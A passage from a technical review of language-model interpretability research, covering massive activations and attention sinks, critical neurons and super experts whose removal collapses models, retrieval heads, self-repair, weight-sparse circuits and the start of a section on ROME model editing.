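In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the massive activations in Qwen3 4B arise in layer 7. The learned normalisation scales just before that layer's feed-forward block magnify the first token more than the others, and the block then does most of the amplifying. Sun, Canziani and colleagues had folded those scales into the weight matrices, so their formula includes the effect without showing it separately.

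Shi and colleagues also tried weakening the constant by masking some of the entries with the largest scales in the input to attention. This reduced the attention sinks without removing them. A fine-tuned Qwen3 4B gained 0.1 to 0.9 points on each of five tests. These small gains suggest that the model doesn't need its constant at full strength.

### Models that survive zeroing

The collapse is not universal. Owen and colleagues repeated the zero-and-mean comparison in about 20 models. Setting massive activations to their mean was harmless practically everywhere, so the values are constants in all these models. Zeroing them had very different effects:

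| Model | Intact perplexity | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6.40 | about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

The first two figures are far worse than uniform guessing, so these models must be assigning almost no probability to tokens that do occur.

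Owen and colleagues found only a weak predictor of which models collapse when their massive activations are zeroed. Collapse is more common when the activations rise sharply in the first layers, stay flat and drop at the end, as in Llama 2 7B. In Falcon 2 11B they rise in several steps, and zeroing them does little. Gemma 7B is an exception, because it collapses even though its activations peak in the last layer. Model family isn't a reliable predictor either, since the two Gemma 3 models respond differently.

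### Designs without spikes or without sinks

If massive activations are a makeshift constant, supplying a proper one should make them unnecessary. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this in GPT-2, a small, early OpenAI model. They gave each attention head an extra learned key k′ and value v′, which act like an additional token that is present and identical in every input. GPT-2 trained this way performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations.

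The result has not carried over well. Owen and colleagues confirmed that the extra key and value shrink the spikes in GPT-2, but the modified model scored worse throughout training on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. In a Llama-style model with a billion weights, the largest activation was 1,512 with the addition and 1,416 without it.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran a broader set of comparisons. They trained Llama-style 7B models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one thing at a time. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

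| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function applied to each entry in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head that depends on the current token's vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| A fixed gate on each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
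| Training only on predictions with long context | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

None of the designs made the model noticeably worse, and the differences in perplexity are too small to rank them. Extra normalisation removed most of the spike but left the sinks. Training only on long contexts removed most of the sinks and made the spike ten times larger. So sinks don't require massive activations, even though massive activations produce them in existing Llama models.

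The team also replaced Llama's feed-forward block with an older type that doesn't multiply two sets of neurons together, and the largest activation was still 3,369. So although Llama makes its spikes with the quadratic amplifier, a model can make them without it.

Gating has the best evidence behind it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current token:

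Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the head's output, X the normalised input to the attention block, W a learned matrix, and σ the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model can now directly switch off a head that has nothing to contribute. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a 15-billion-weight model trained on 400 billion tokens, perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8 to 60.8. The gates added less than 2% to the running time. In a 1.7-billion-weight model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity improved less, from 6.18 to 6.13.

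Other changes to the architecture fail to prevent massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tests the idea that they arise because the residual stream has to hold both intermediate work and the answer. It adds a separate, protected channel for the answer to models with 160 and 290 million weights. The same outlier still formed at the first token inside that channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the outlier larger.

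The training method also matters. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) argues that the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, aligns the outliers with single entries of the stream. It attributes their growth to weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps weights small. That explanation doesn't fit easily with a run by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, in which switching off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275.

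### Open models in 2026

Few of these remedies have clearly removed the spikes from widely used models. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran the same 5,000 texts through 24 recent models from eight families. They count 20 models whose activations still meet the definition of massive, but their published values for two of these, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3.5 27B, fall short of the 1,000-fold ratio.

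The Qwen3.5 models stand out for their low peaks, between about 120 and 960, whereas the older Qwen3 8B reached 17,664. Gating is a likely reason, since the Qwen team, which includes Qiu and colleagues, built its gate into Qwen3-Next in 2025. Chen and colleagues do not claim a cause.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has a learned term in each head's softmax that lets the head attend to nothing, similar to the explicit bias that worked in GPT-2. Its peak activation was 43,008. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 have the extra normalisation after each block, yet Gemma 3 27B had the largest peak, at 696,320. Normalisation includes a learned scale, so it doesn't firmly limit what a block can write, and in the Gemma models the values build up gradually over many layers. Changing the numerical format of such models needs care, because the 16-bit format float16 only goes up to about 65,500 and larger values become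 infinities.

However, zeroing large activations doesn't always damage a model much. When Owen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations in Gemma 3 12B, its performance barely declined, whereas Llama 3.2 1B's collapsed even though its activations peaked at only about 400. The damage depends on whether later layers rely on the constant value these activations supply.

The fragility of Llama 2 therefore comes largely from its design and training. Ungated softmax attention doesn't let a head directly output zero, and normalising only before each block lets one early block write a value that dominates what most later blocks read. Models that change either feature predict text about as well, so language ability doesn't depend on a few irreplaceable numbers. Whether the new designs are robust is less certain. Sun, Canziani and colleagues, and Qiu and colleagues, measured spikes, sinks and performance,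 but they did not zero the largest remaining values to see whether their models would still collapse. Their models might, because Gemma 3 4B collapses in that test despite having the extra normalisation.

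## Critical neurons and critical experts in larger models

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. In every model they found a few neurons, which they call critical neurons, that badly damaged the model when removed together. Even the largest models had them, though larger models might be expected to spread their work more evenly and so depend less on any one part.

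Their search has two stages. They first feed the model a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, add random noise to the token vectors 100 times, and record how far each neuron's value moves on average:

Imp(s) = average of |A_s(clean) − A_s(noisy)|

They then zero the highest-ranked neuron, then the top two, and so on, until perplexity on the passage has risen at least tenfold. The search stopped after 3 to 45 neurons, and the number did not depend clearly on the model's size. These are some of the results, with perplexity measured on WikiText-103:

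| Model | Neurons zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3 | 18.18 | 1.76 million |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11 | 12.37 | 401 |
| Gemma 7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |

The perplexity rise of "up to 20 orders of magnitude" in the paper's abstract comes from Gemma 7B, although the same sentence mentions a 72-billion-weight model. In Qwen2.5 72B, perplexity rose about 2,200-fold, which is still enough to make the output meaningless. The evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5 32B, where zeroing 1,000 neurons was not enough when Qin and colleagues required a hundredfold rise instead of a tenfold one.

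Performance often collapses abruptly as more critical neurons are zeroed. When asked for the capital of France, a 70B Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained for reasoning gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one critical neuron zeroed and 0.46 with two. With all three zeroed, the probability was 0.000005, and 30,697 other tokens ranked higher.

### What counts as a neuron

Qin and colleagues say that the 72B model has over 1.1 billion neurons, so three neurons are about one in 380 million. The paper does not clearly define what counts as a neuron. Qwen2.5 72B has 80 layers with 29,568 feed-forward neurons each, about 2.4 million in total, and three of those would be about one in 800,000.

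The number of neurons in a model depends heavily on how a neuron is defined. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat each row or column of certain weight matrices as a neuron and count 1,245,184 in Llama 3.1 8B. That total matches one unit for each output of the four attention matrices and two for each feed-forward neuron. The percentages that Qin and colleagues give for Llama 3 8B, which has the same dimensions, imply about 226 million neurons.

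Most of the critical neurons are in down-projections, in the first or last layers. A "neuron" here is probably one of the matrix's outputs, which is one entry that the block writes to the residual stream. In the 72B model, each such output depends on 29,568 weights, so zeroing three of them removes the effect of about 89,000 weights, or one in 800,000. The slides that Qin and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026 put the critical neurons at about 10⁻⁸ of "total parameters", which on this reading is too low by a factor of roughly 100. The collapse is real either way, but the reported fraction is little evidence of how concentrated the model's abilities are.

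### Whether these neurons write the constant

Qin and colleagues did not try mean ablation, so their main experiment cannot distinguish a neuron that carries information from one that supplies a constant. They did multiply the critical neurons' values by various factors. In Llama 3.3 70B, whose intact perplexity was 5.54 in this test, the results were:

| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.52 |
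| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3.85 million |
| −1 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 1,296 |

Reversing the sign of every value did far less harm than removing the values. We would expect this if the neurons write massive activations, because the root mean square in the normalisation step ignores sign. This account doesn't obviously explain why the model fails at 30% strength but works at 50%.

In Llama 3.2 1B, Qin and colleagues found four critical neurons and zeroed every combination of them. Zeroing any three left perplexity between 22 and 25, but zeroing all four raised it to 1.6 million. They infer that the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit. A simpler possible explanation for the sudden collapse is that each neuron writes a large value to a different entry of the hidden state. If the four values are equal and much larger than the other entries, removing three only halves the root mean square,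 since √(1/4) = 1/2. Removing the fourth drops it to the level of the ordinary entries.

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support for this. Using the spike search developed for super weights, they traced the massive activations of Llama 3.2 1B back to four individual weights. All four take their input from one neuron in the second layer, and each writes to a different entry. Removing them made the model repeat itself. This confirms that the null result of Subramanian and colleagues for this model came from their search method. Nobody has checked whether these four entries are the four critical neurons.

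Some evidence points the other way. Ranking neurons by the size of their activations should find massive activations easily, yet Qin and colleagues report that zeroing neurons chosen this way, even 1,000 of them, did much less damage in three 70B-class models. They also report that masking left the normalisation values unchanged in every layer. But a change of exactly zero is implausible in a model whose perplexity has risen 90,000-fold, and they may have compared the learned scales, which masking cannot affect. The paper leaves the connection to attention sinks for future work.

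Ji and colleagues did replace their neurons with constants, but they had selected a different set. They ran four prompts (general knowledge, mathematics, code and a question in Chinese) and kept the neurons that were among the most active on all four. Zeroing 90 of these "keystone neurons" in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B reduced its scores on four benchmarks to zero. The scores also fell to zero when they set each neuron to its mean value over a response, or to its value at the first generated token.

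Ji and colleagues conclude that the model depends on keystone neurons' exact values at each token. That would distinguish these neurons from massive activations, which can be replaced with their mean without much harm to the model. Some doubt remains because both constants in the test come from generated text, while massive activations usually occur at the first token of the prompt. If the replacement also covered the prompt, it would have erased any spike there instead of preserving it.

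A model that scores zero because it can no longer produce an acceptable answer may still predict existing text fairly well. In Qwen3 8B, zeroing 126 keystone neurons reduced all four scores to zero but raised perplexity on WikiText-2 only from 15.7 to 23.7.

The same team found that training only keystone neurons worked well, whereas Subramanian and colleagues saw a collapse when they trained only the largest weights. With 10,000 mathematics examples, keystone-only training raised Llama 3.2 1B's score on a set of school problems from 29.3% to 50.3%, while training all its weights raised it to 45.0%. For the 8B model, keystone-only training raised the score slightly, from 83.4% to 84.3%, but full training lowered it to 70.1%, which makes full training a poor baseline. The main comparison does not include training an equal number of random neurons, so the gain may come from changing few weights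 rather than these particular ones.

### Models that also read images

In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) applied a similar search to two models that describe images. LLaVA-1.5-7B collapsed when they zeroed five neurons in its gate matrices, or four outputs of its down-projections. Zeroing the same ones caused collapse for all ten kinds of object in the test pictures. InstructBLIP, a model of similar size, collapsed only when they zeroed at least 1,200 neurons in the gate matrices or at least 1,000 outputs of the down-projections, and the number varied widely with the object.

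LLaVA's language model is a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. Two of its four critical outputs are in the second layer and two are in the 31st, the layers where Llama 2 7B writes and later cancels its massive activations. Su and colleagues also found that LLaVA's super weights write to entries 1,415 and 2,533, the same two that hold those activations. So the critical outputs in LLaVA are very likely the ones that create and remove the massive activations.

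InstructBLIP's apparent robustness is harder to interpret. Its language model is derived from the original Llama-7B, which can break when a single weight is removed. Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation alone but ranked InstructBLIP's by activation multiplied by gradient, so the InstructBLIP search may have missed the most important neurons. They acknowledge that their method finds a set of neurons large enough to cause collapse but doesn't show that it is the smallest such set.

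Damage to LLaVA's visual parts had a different effect. The model stopped describing the right object only after the team zeroed 17–30% of its image encoder or 61–97% of the part that connects the encoder to the language model. Even then, its perplexity rose at most about fivefold.

### Weights multiplied by their gradients

In July 2026, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, proposed a way to search for individual weights without looking for spikes. For a weight θ_i and the model's loss ℓ, the score is

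WAG_i = −θ_i × ∂ℓ/∂θ_i

The gradient ∂ℓ/∂θ_i is the change in loss per unit change in the weight. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −θ_i, so the score estimates how much the loss would rise. For example, if a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, setting the weight to zero should raise the loss by about 0.1.

Zeroing the roughly 1,500 highest-scoring weights in Llama 3.2 3B, about one in two million, brought its performance close to zero on most of the four tests of coding, mathematics and common sense. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by value or gradient alone did much less damage. Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 12B showed the same pattern. With 8,000 weights zeroed, Qwen3 4B answered a problem about a boy called Greg by repeating his name.

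Zeroing the weights with the most negative scores was just as destructive, although the formula predicts that deleting them should reduce the loss. The formula is accurate only for small changes, so it seems to find sensitive weights without reliably predicting what happens when many of them are deleted together. Most of the selected weights are in the last layers, whereas super weights are usually near the start. This may therefore be a different way to break a model, and it involves hundreds of times as many weights.

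### Experts that every text needs

Many of the largest open models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one. A small router scores them for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. If G_i is the router's share for expert i, the layer's output for a token h is

Σ G_i × Expert_i(h), summed over the selected experts

Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 48 layers with 128 experts each, or 6,144 in total, and uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token. One might expect spreading the work across so many experts to make a model less fragile.

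Su and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models also depend on a few critical components. They looked for experts with extreme outputs in the layers where massive activations form, and called these super experts. They then made the model skip the super experts whenever the router chose them.

| Model | Experts removed | Perplexity | Accuracy on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 to 59.86 | 88.0% to 1.4% |
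| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.33 to 5.18 | 97.6% to 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 to 10.75 | 37.8% to 9.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 to 6.23 | 57.3% to 24.3% |

The first two models were tested on harder mathematics problems than the other two. Removing the same number of randomly chosen experts had almost no effect on any of the four.

Perplexity alone can mislead, as DeepSeek-R1 shows. Its perplexity of 5.18 is no worse than that of an intact Llama 2 7B, yet it failed every problem from two mathematics competitions, and on the harder test it usually repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Perplexity on human text does not measure the errors that build up when a reasoning model generates thousands of tokens, each based on its own earlier output.

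The mechanism resembles the one in Llama 2. The router in Qwen3-30B-A3B strongly favours the super experts for the first token, and three of them, in successive layers, build up a massive activation in the same entry of the residual stream. When Su and colleagues removed all three, the massive activation disappeared and attention to the first token fell by about 90%. DeepSeek-R1 is a less clean example because five of its ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router, and a random sample of experts would rarely include many shared ones.

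Removing a whole expert deletes millions of weights, but removing individual weights can also be enough to disrupt a model. Wesel tested four models for the company Ceramic, and only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text. Its critical weights were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. Su and colleagues also found that removing one weight from each of these experts made Qwen3-30B-A3B repeat itself.

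Wesel suggests that the difference comes from load balancing, a training penalty that stops the router from overusing a few experts. Qwen3's training applied the penalty across large batches of text, which lets experts specialise more than balancing every small batch would. Wesel did not test this explanation, because that would require expensive training runs. The evaluation was also small, with 570 multiple-choice questions, and the damaged Qwen3 still scored better on them than guessing would. The published samples of nonsense were generated with unusually random sampling. At ordinary settings, the damaged model often ended its reply immediately.

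### Scale, architecture and closed models

Size alone has not protected models from this kind of failure. Small critical sets exist in dense models with 70 billion weights, in the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, where Oh and colleagues found one, and in DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. The dependence also seems to form early in training. Zeroing the same seven neurons broke Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 at 70B, and the super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B were the same before and after it was trained as an assistant.

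Architecture and training matter more than size, but the evidence doesn't yet show which features are responsible. Mixture-of-experts models can depend on a few experts without depending on a single weight in each. Comparisons between model families are unreliable because researchers used different searches, units and definitions of failure. A large critical set may only mean that the search missed a smaller one.

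All these experiments used models whose weights anyone can download. Ji and colleagues list proprietary frontier systems as an open question, and no public study has run these ablations on the strongest closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Their developers could do so, but outside researchers cannot zero a neuron without access to the weights.

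## Small circuits that carry one skill

A model that loses its super weight fails at everything, but a model can also lose one ability and still write fluently. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found an example in the attention heads that copy facts out of a long document. They switched off the most important of these heads in a version of Llama 2 7B, then asked what the document recommended doing in San Francisco. The document recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, but the model answered "go to the beach".

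### Heads that copy from a document

To find these heads, the team hid one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. As the model writes its answer, a head scores a hit if the token it attends to most is in the needle and is also the token the model writes next. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle it copies this way:

retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all tokens in the needle

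Wu and colleagues scored each head by the fraction of the needle's tokens it copied, so a head that copied 9 of 10 tokens scored 0.9. They averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Only 3–6% of heads passed, and 45–73% scored zero. Fine-tuned models had nearly the same retrieval heads as their base models, so the heads probably form in pre-training.

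Switching off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on new needle tests below 50%. Switching off 50 random heads did much less harm. The skill failed gradually as more heads were switched off. A model's answer might at first include the sandwich but leave out the park, and later be entirely made up.

Wu and colleagues then tested the chat version of Mistral 7B on other tasks. Its score on questions about recent news articles fell by up to 23%. On three standard question sets, it did about as well as before when it had to answer immediately, but much worse when it reasoned step by step, because each step has to refer back to the question and to earlier steps. One of the three sets, GSM8K, contains school mathematics problems that a 7B model seldom solves without writing out the steps, so its score for immediate answers had little room to fall. The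 result on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, is better evidence that the rest of the model still worked.

In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) confirmed the main result in newer models. In OLMo 2 7B, switching off 87 retrieval heads (8.5% of all its heads) lowered recall of a hidden passphrase from 100% to zero. Switching off 87 random heads had no effect.

It is less clear which heads belong in the set. Bayram compared two detection methods. Of the heads that either method picked, both picked only 47% in OLMo 2 and 22% in Qwen2.5 7B. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that scoring heads on exact copying can miss those that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it.

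The set of active retrieval heads also changes as the model writes. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, recorded which heads in Llama 3.1 8B were copying at each token. On average 13 heads copied at once, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at some point. Switching off the heads that were copying at that moment did far more damage than switching off the same number from a fixed list. When the team removed up to 20 of the active heads, other retrieval heads became active, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero. For this experiment, the team ran the model once to see which heads copied the answer, then removed those heads and ran it again. The result shows that the active heads matter, but it doesn't provide a list of heads that a developer could delete in advance.

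### When other heads take over

Sometimes the replacements are good enough to hide the loss. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and GPT-2 preferred it to the other name 99.3% of the time. The researchers traced this to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which works roughly as follows:

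1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared.
2. Other heads pass this information to the last token, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The team measured performance by the logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" before the softmax. It averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". To remove a head, they replaced its output with its mean output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This kept the grammatical information but removed the information about which name was repeated.

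When the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had started copying the name. The researchers labelled the eight strongest of these "backup name movers". Four had already behaved much like name movers, while the others had behaved differently. This ablation alone would make the heads that normally write the answer seem almost irrelevant.

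Researchers call this self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that the network learns not to depend on any one part. But *The Hydra Effect* reports self-repair in a 7B Chinchilla model from DeepMind that was trained without dropout. The researchers removed one attention layer at a time while the model recalled facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score but now lowered it less.

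Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. The final normalisation step may have accounted for 30% of the repair. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream a little smaller, so this step divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Removing a massive activation has the same effect, but large enough to ruin the model's output.

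Larger models may repair themselves less. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed retrieval heads while models did the "Mary and John" task, and accounted for the damage with an exact identity:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the contribution of the removed heads, and H is the harm that reaches the output. R is the gain from heads that normally suppress the answer and now suppress it less, B is the net change in all the other heads and feed-forward blocks, and N is the effect of normalisation. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, R was 0.32 and B was 0.51, out of a total repair of 0.97.

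The team then compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. When the removed heads had contributed 0.5, the model with 410 million weights repaired all of the loss, and its output was slightly better than before. The model with 12 billion weights repaired only about a quarter. This is partly because the small model normally suppresses its own answer much more strongly, so it has more suppression to release. The trend also appeared in the OPT model family, but it concerns one simple task, and 12 billion weights is small by current standards.

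Redundancy also depends on the model's design. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tests image-reading models on pictures that contradict what the models learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed many answers, and for 85.5% of those answers, no single head's removal was enough to cause the change. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect.

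Backup heads are hard to find in an intact model because they may do little until something else fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore removes the main heads first, then looks for heads that have become important. On the "Mary and John" task, a known backup ranked above another head chosen at random 94% of the time. The method worked almost as well on two other sentence patterns.

Self-repair makes ablation understate what a component does. A researcher who tests only one skill can just as easily overstate how specialized a component is. For example, the super expert in Mixtral 8x7B would look like a mathematics expert to anyone who measured only mathematics.

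### Models trained to have small circuits

Circuits in ordinary models are hard to isolate partly because most neurons connect to thousands of others and take part in many tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid this problem by training small models on Python code and zeroing all but the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left.

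The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task with every other node fixed at its mean activation. A node here is a neuron, or one channel through which a block reads or writes. The search stopped at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

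The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first feed-forward block respond to the opening quotation mark. One detects that it is a quotation mark, and the other records whether it is single or double. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

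Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well. When Gao and colleagues kept a circuit and fixed everything else at its mean, the model could still do the task, so the circuit was sufficient under that replacement. It was also necessary, since removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

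One circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. This led to the prediction that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The prediction held in both the full sparse model and dense models of similar ability.

Sparse models are easier to understand but need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. Making the weights sparser without changing the model's total size also makes it worse at predicting text. Larger models ease this trade-off, but the team had not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They expect that sparse models will probably never match the most capable dense ones.

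*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a forum post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, challenges the sufficiency test. Among similar models trained on simple stories, sparse ones again usually had smaller circuits. But the search for circuits also found one for a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. That circuit had about 30 nodes and was right more than 95% of the time, whereas choosing the correct pronoun took about 10 nodes. The search can apparently assemble a circuit for something the model doesn't do if it has enough parts to choose from.

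In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The author searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many did this and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those sentences right, so it must have been doing something else.

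These results show that a small circuit can pass a sufficiency test without being the one the model uses. They don't directly refute the OpenAI circuits, because the author replaced the missing nodes with zeros instead of means, and says in hindsight that means might have given more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues' necessity test and their prediction about long lists are stronger evidence than a sufficiency test, because both involve the full model.

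### Whether ordinary models divide as neatly

Dense models certainly contain parts that matter much more for one skill than for others, such as retrieval heads. There is also some evidence for finer divisions. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of ordinary feed-forward neurons can be as small as those made of features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break activations into more meaningful pieces. So circuits in dense models may be smaller than researchers had assumed.

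A small circuit can still share its parts with other circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that one weight can play a different role in each of many circuits. Many of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, but this was not true of dense models. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) likewise found that a skill often doesn't correspond to any set of parts that researchers can remove.

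Even sparse models don't separate perfectly into circuits. The main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Removing those components could therefore affect other tasks, and a test that measures only string closing would miss those effects.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They suggest doing the same for a narrow set of behaviours such as deception or refusal. The experiment shows that the dense model uses this information in a form researchers can manipulate, but it doesn't show that the model keeps the skill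 in separate parts.

### Telling a support from a part for one skill

These four tests together help distinguish a component that supports the whole model from one that serves a particular skill, but no single test is enough.

| Test | General support | Part for one skill | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity: remove the part, then measure unrelated skills and perplexity | Almost everything gets worse | One skill and the tasks that need it get worse | Testing only the skill of interest |
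| Mean ablation: replace its output with an average | Little harm if it supplies a constant | The skill suffers, because the output has to vary with the text | Backups can hide the loss |
| Transfer: try new topics, wordings and formats | Harm on almost any text | Harm wherever the skill is needed | The circuit may fit only the examples used to find it |
| Brief retraining on text that doesn't use the skill | All abilities should return together | The skill should stay weak | Ordinary text may exercise the skill unnoticed |

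Retrieval heads do well on the selectivity test and fairly well on the transfer test. Massive activations fail the selectivity test in models like Llama 2, and mean ablation shows why. The keystone neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are harder to classify, because they look like a general support in the selectivity test but not under mean ablation.

The last row is mostly a prediction, because the experiments on retrieval heads and name movers switched off heads in trained models without retraining the models afterward. For general supports, there is some evidence, since OLMo-1B was quickly repaired after it lost a super weight.

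### What durable removal would take

Suppose a developer wanted to remove GPT-2's ability to pick out the indirect object. Deleting the name movers would achieve almost nothing, because the backups would take over immediately. Deleting the backups as well might stop the copying, but the earlier heads would still mark "John" as the repeated name, and any head could still attend to "Mary" in the text. With a little training, another head would probably learn to do the copying again.

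A lasting intervention would therefore have to remove every route to the skill, including routes the intact model doesn't use. It would also have to work for every way of asking. Llama 3.1 8B had 238 heads that copied text, with only 13 active at a time, which suggests how large the full set can be.

The circuit would also need to be nearly exclusive to the skill. Otherwise, deleting it would damage other abilities, and training to repair them could bring the unwanted skill back. This is a serious obstacle when the skill is built from general abilities that the developer wants to keep, such as copying from a document.

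Finally, the model should not be able to relearn the skill easily after the deletion. A developer could check this by comparing the training needed to restore the skill with the training a similar model needs to learn it for the first time. If restoring it takes much less training, the deletion has left most of what the skill depends on in place. Ordinary training does little to keep a skill this separate from the rest of the model, so some researchers try to confine it to removable parts during training.

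## Model edits that break the whole model

A developer might edit a single fact in a model because the fact is out of date, wrong or dangerous, and retraining would cost too much. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the best-known methods for doing this, ROME (rank-one model editing). ROME nearly always changes the answer it targets, but with certain facts a single edit left the model unable to write coherent text.

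### One fact, one formula

ROME edits facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle". It changes only W, the down-projection matrix of one middle layer. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store of keys and values, unrelated to those in attention. The neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle" form a key k, and the output Wk is the value, which contains the information this layer adds about the Space Needle.

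To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It puts 50 short random texts in front of the subject, one at a time, and averages the neuron values at the subject's last token. This average is the key k*.
2. It searches for an output vector v* that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages vectors that also change how the model completes "The Space Needle is a".
3. It changes W so that k* produces v*.

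The last step needs no training, because the new matrix Ŵ follows from a formula:

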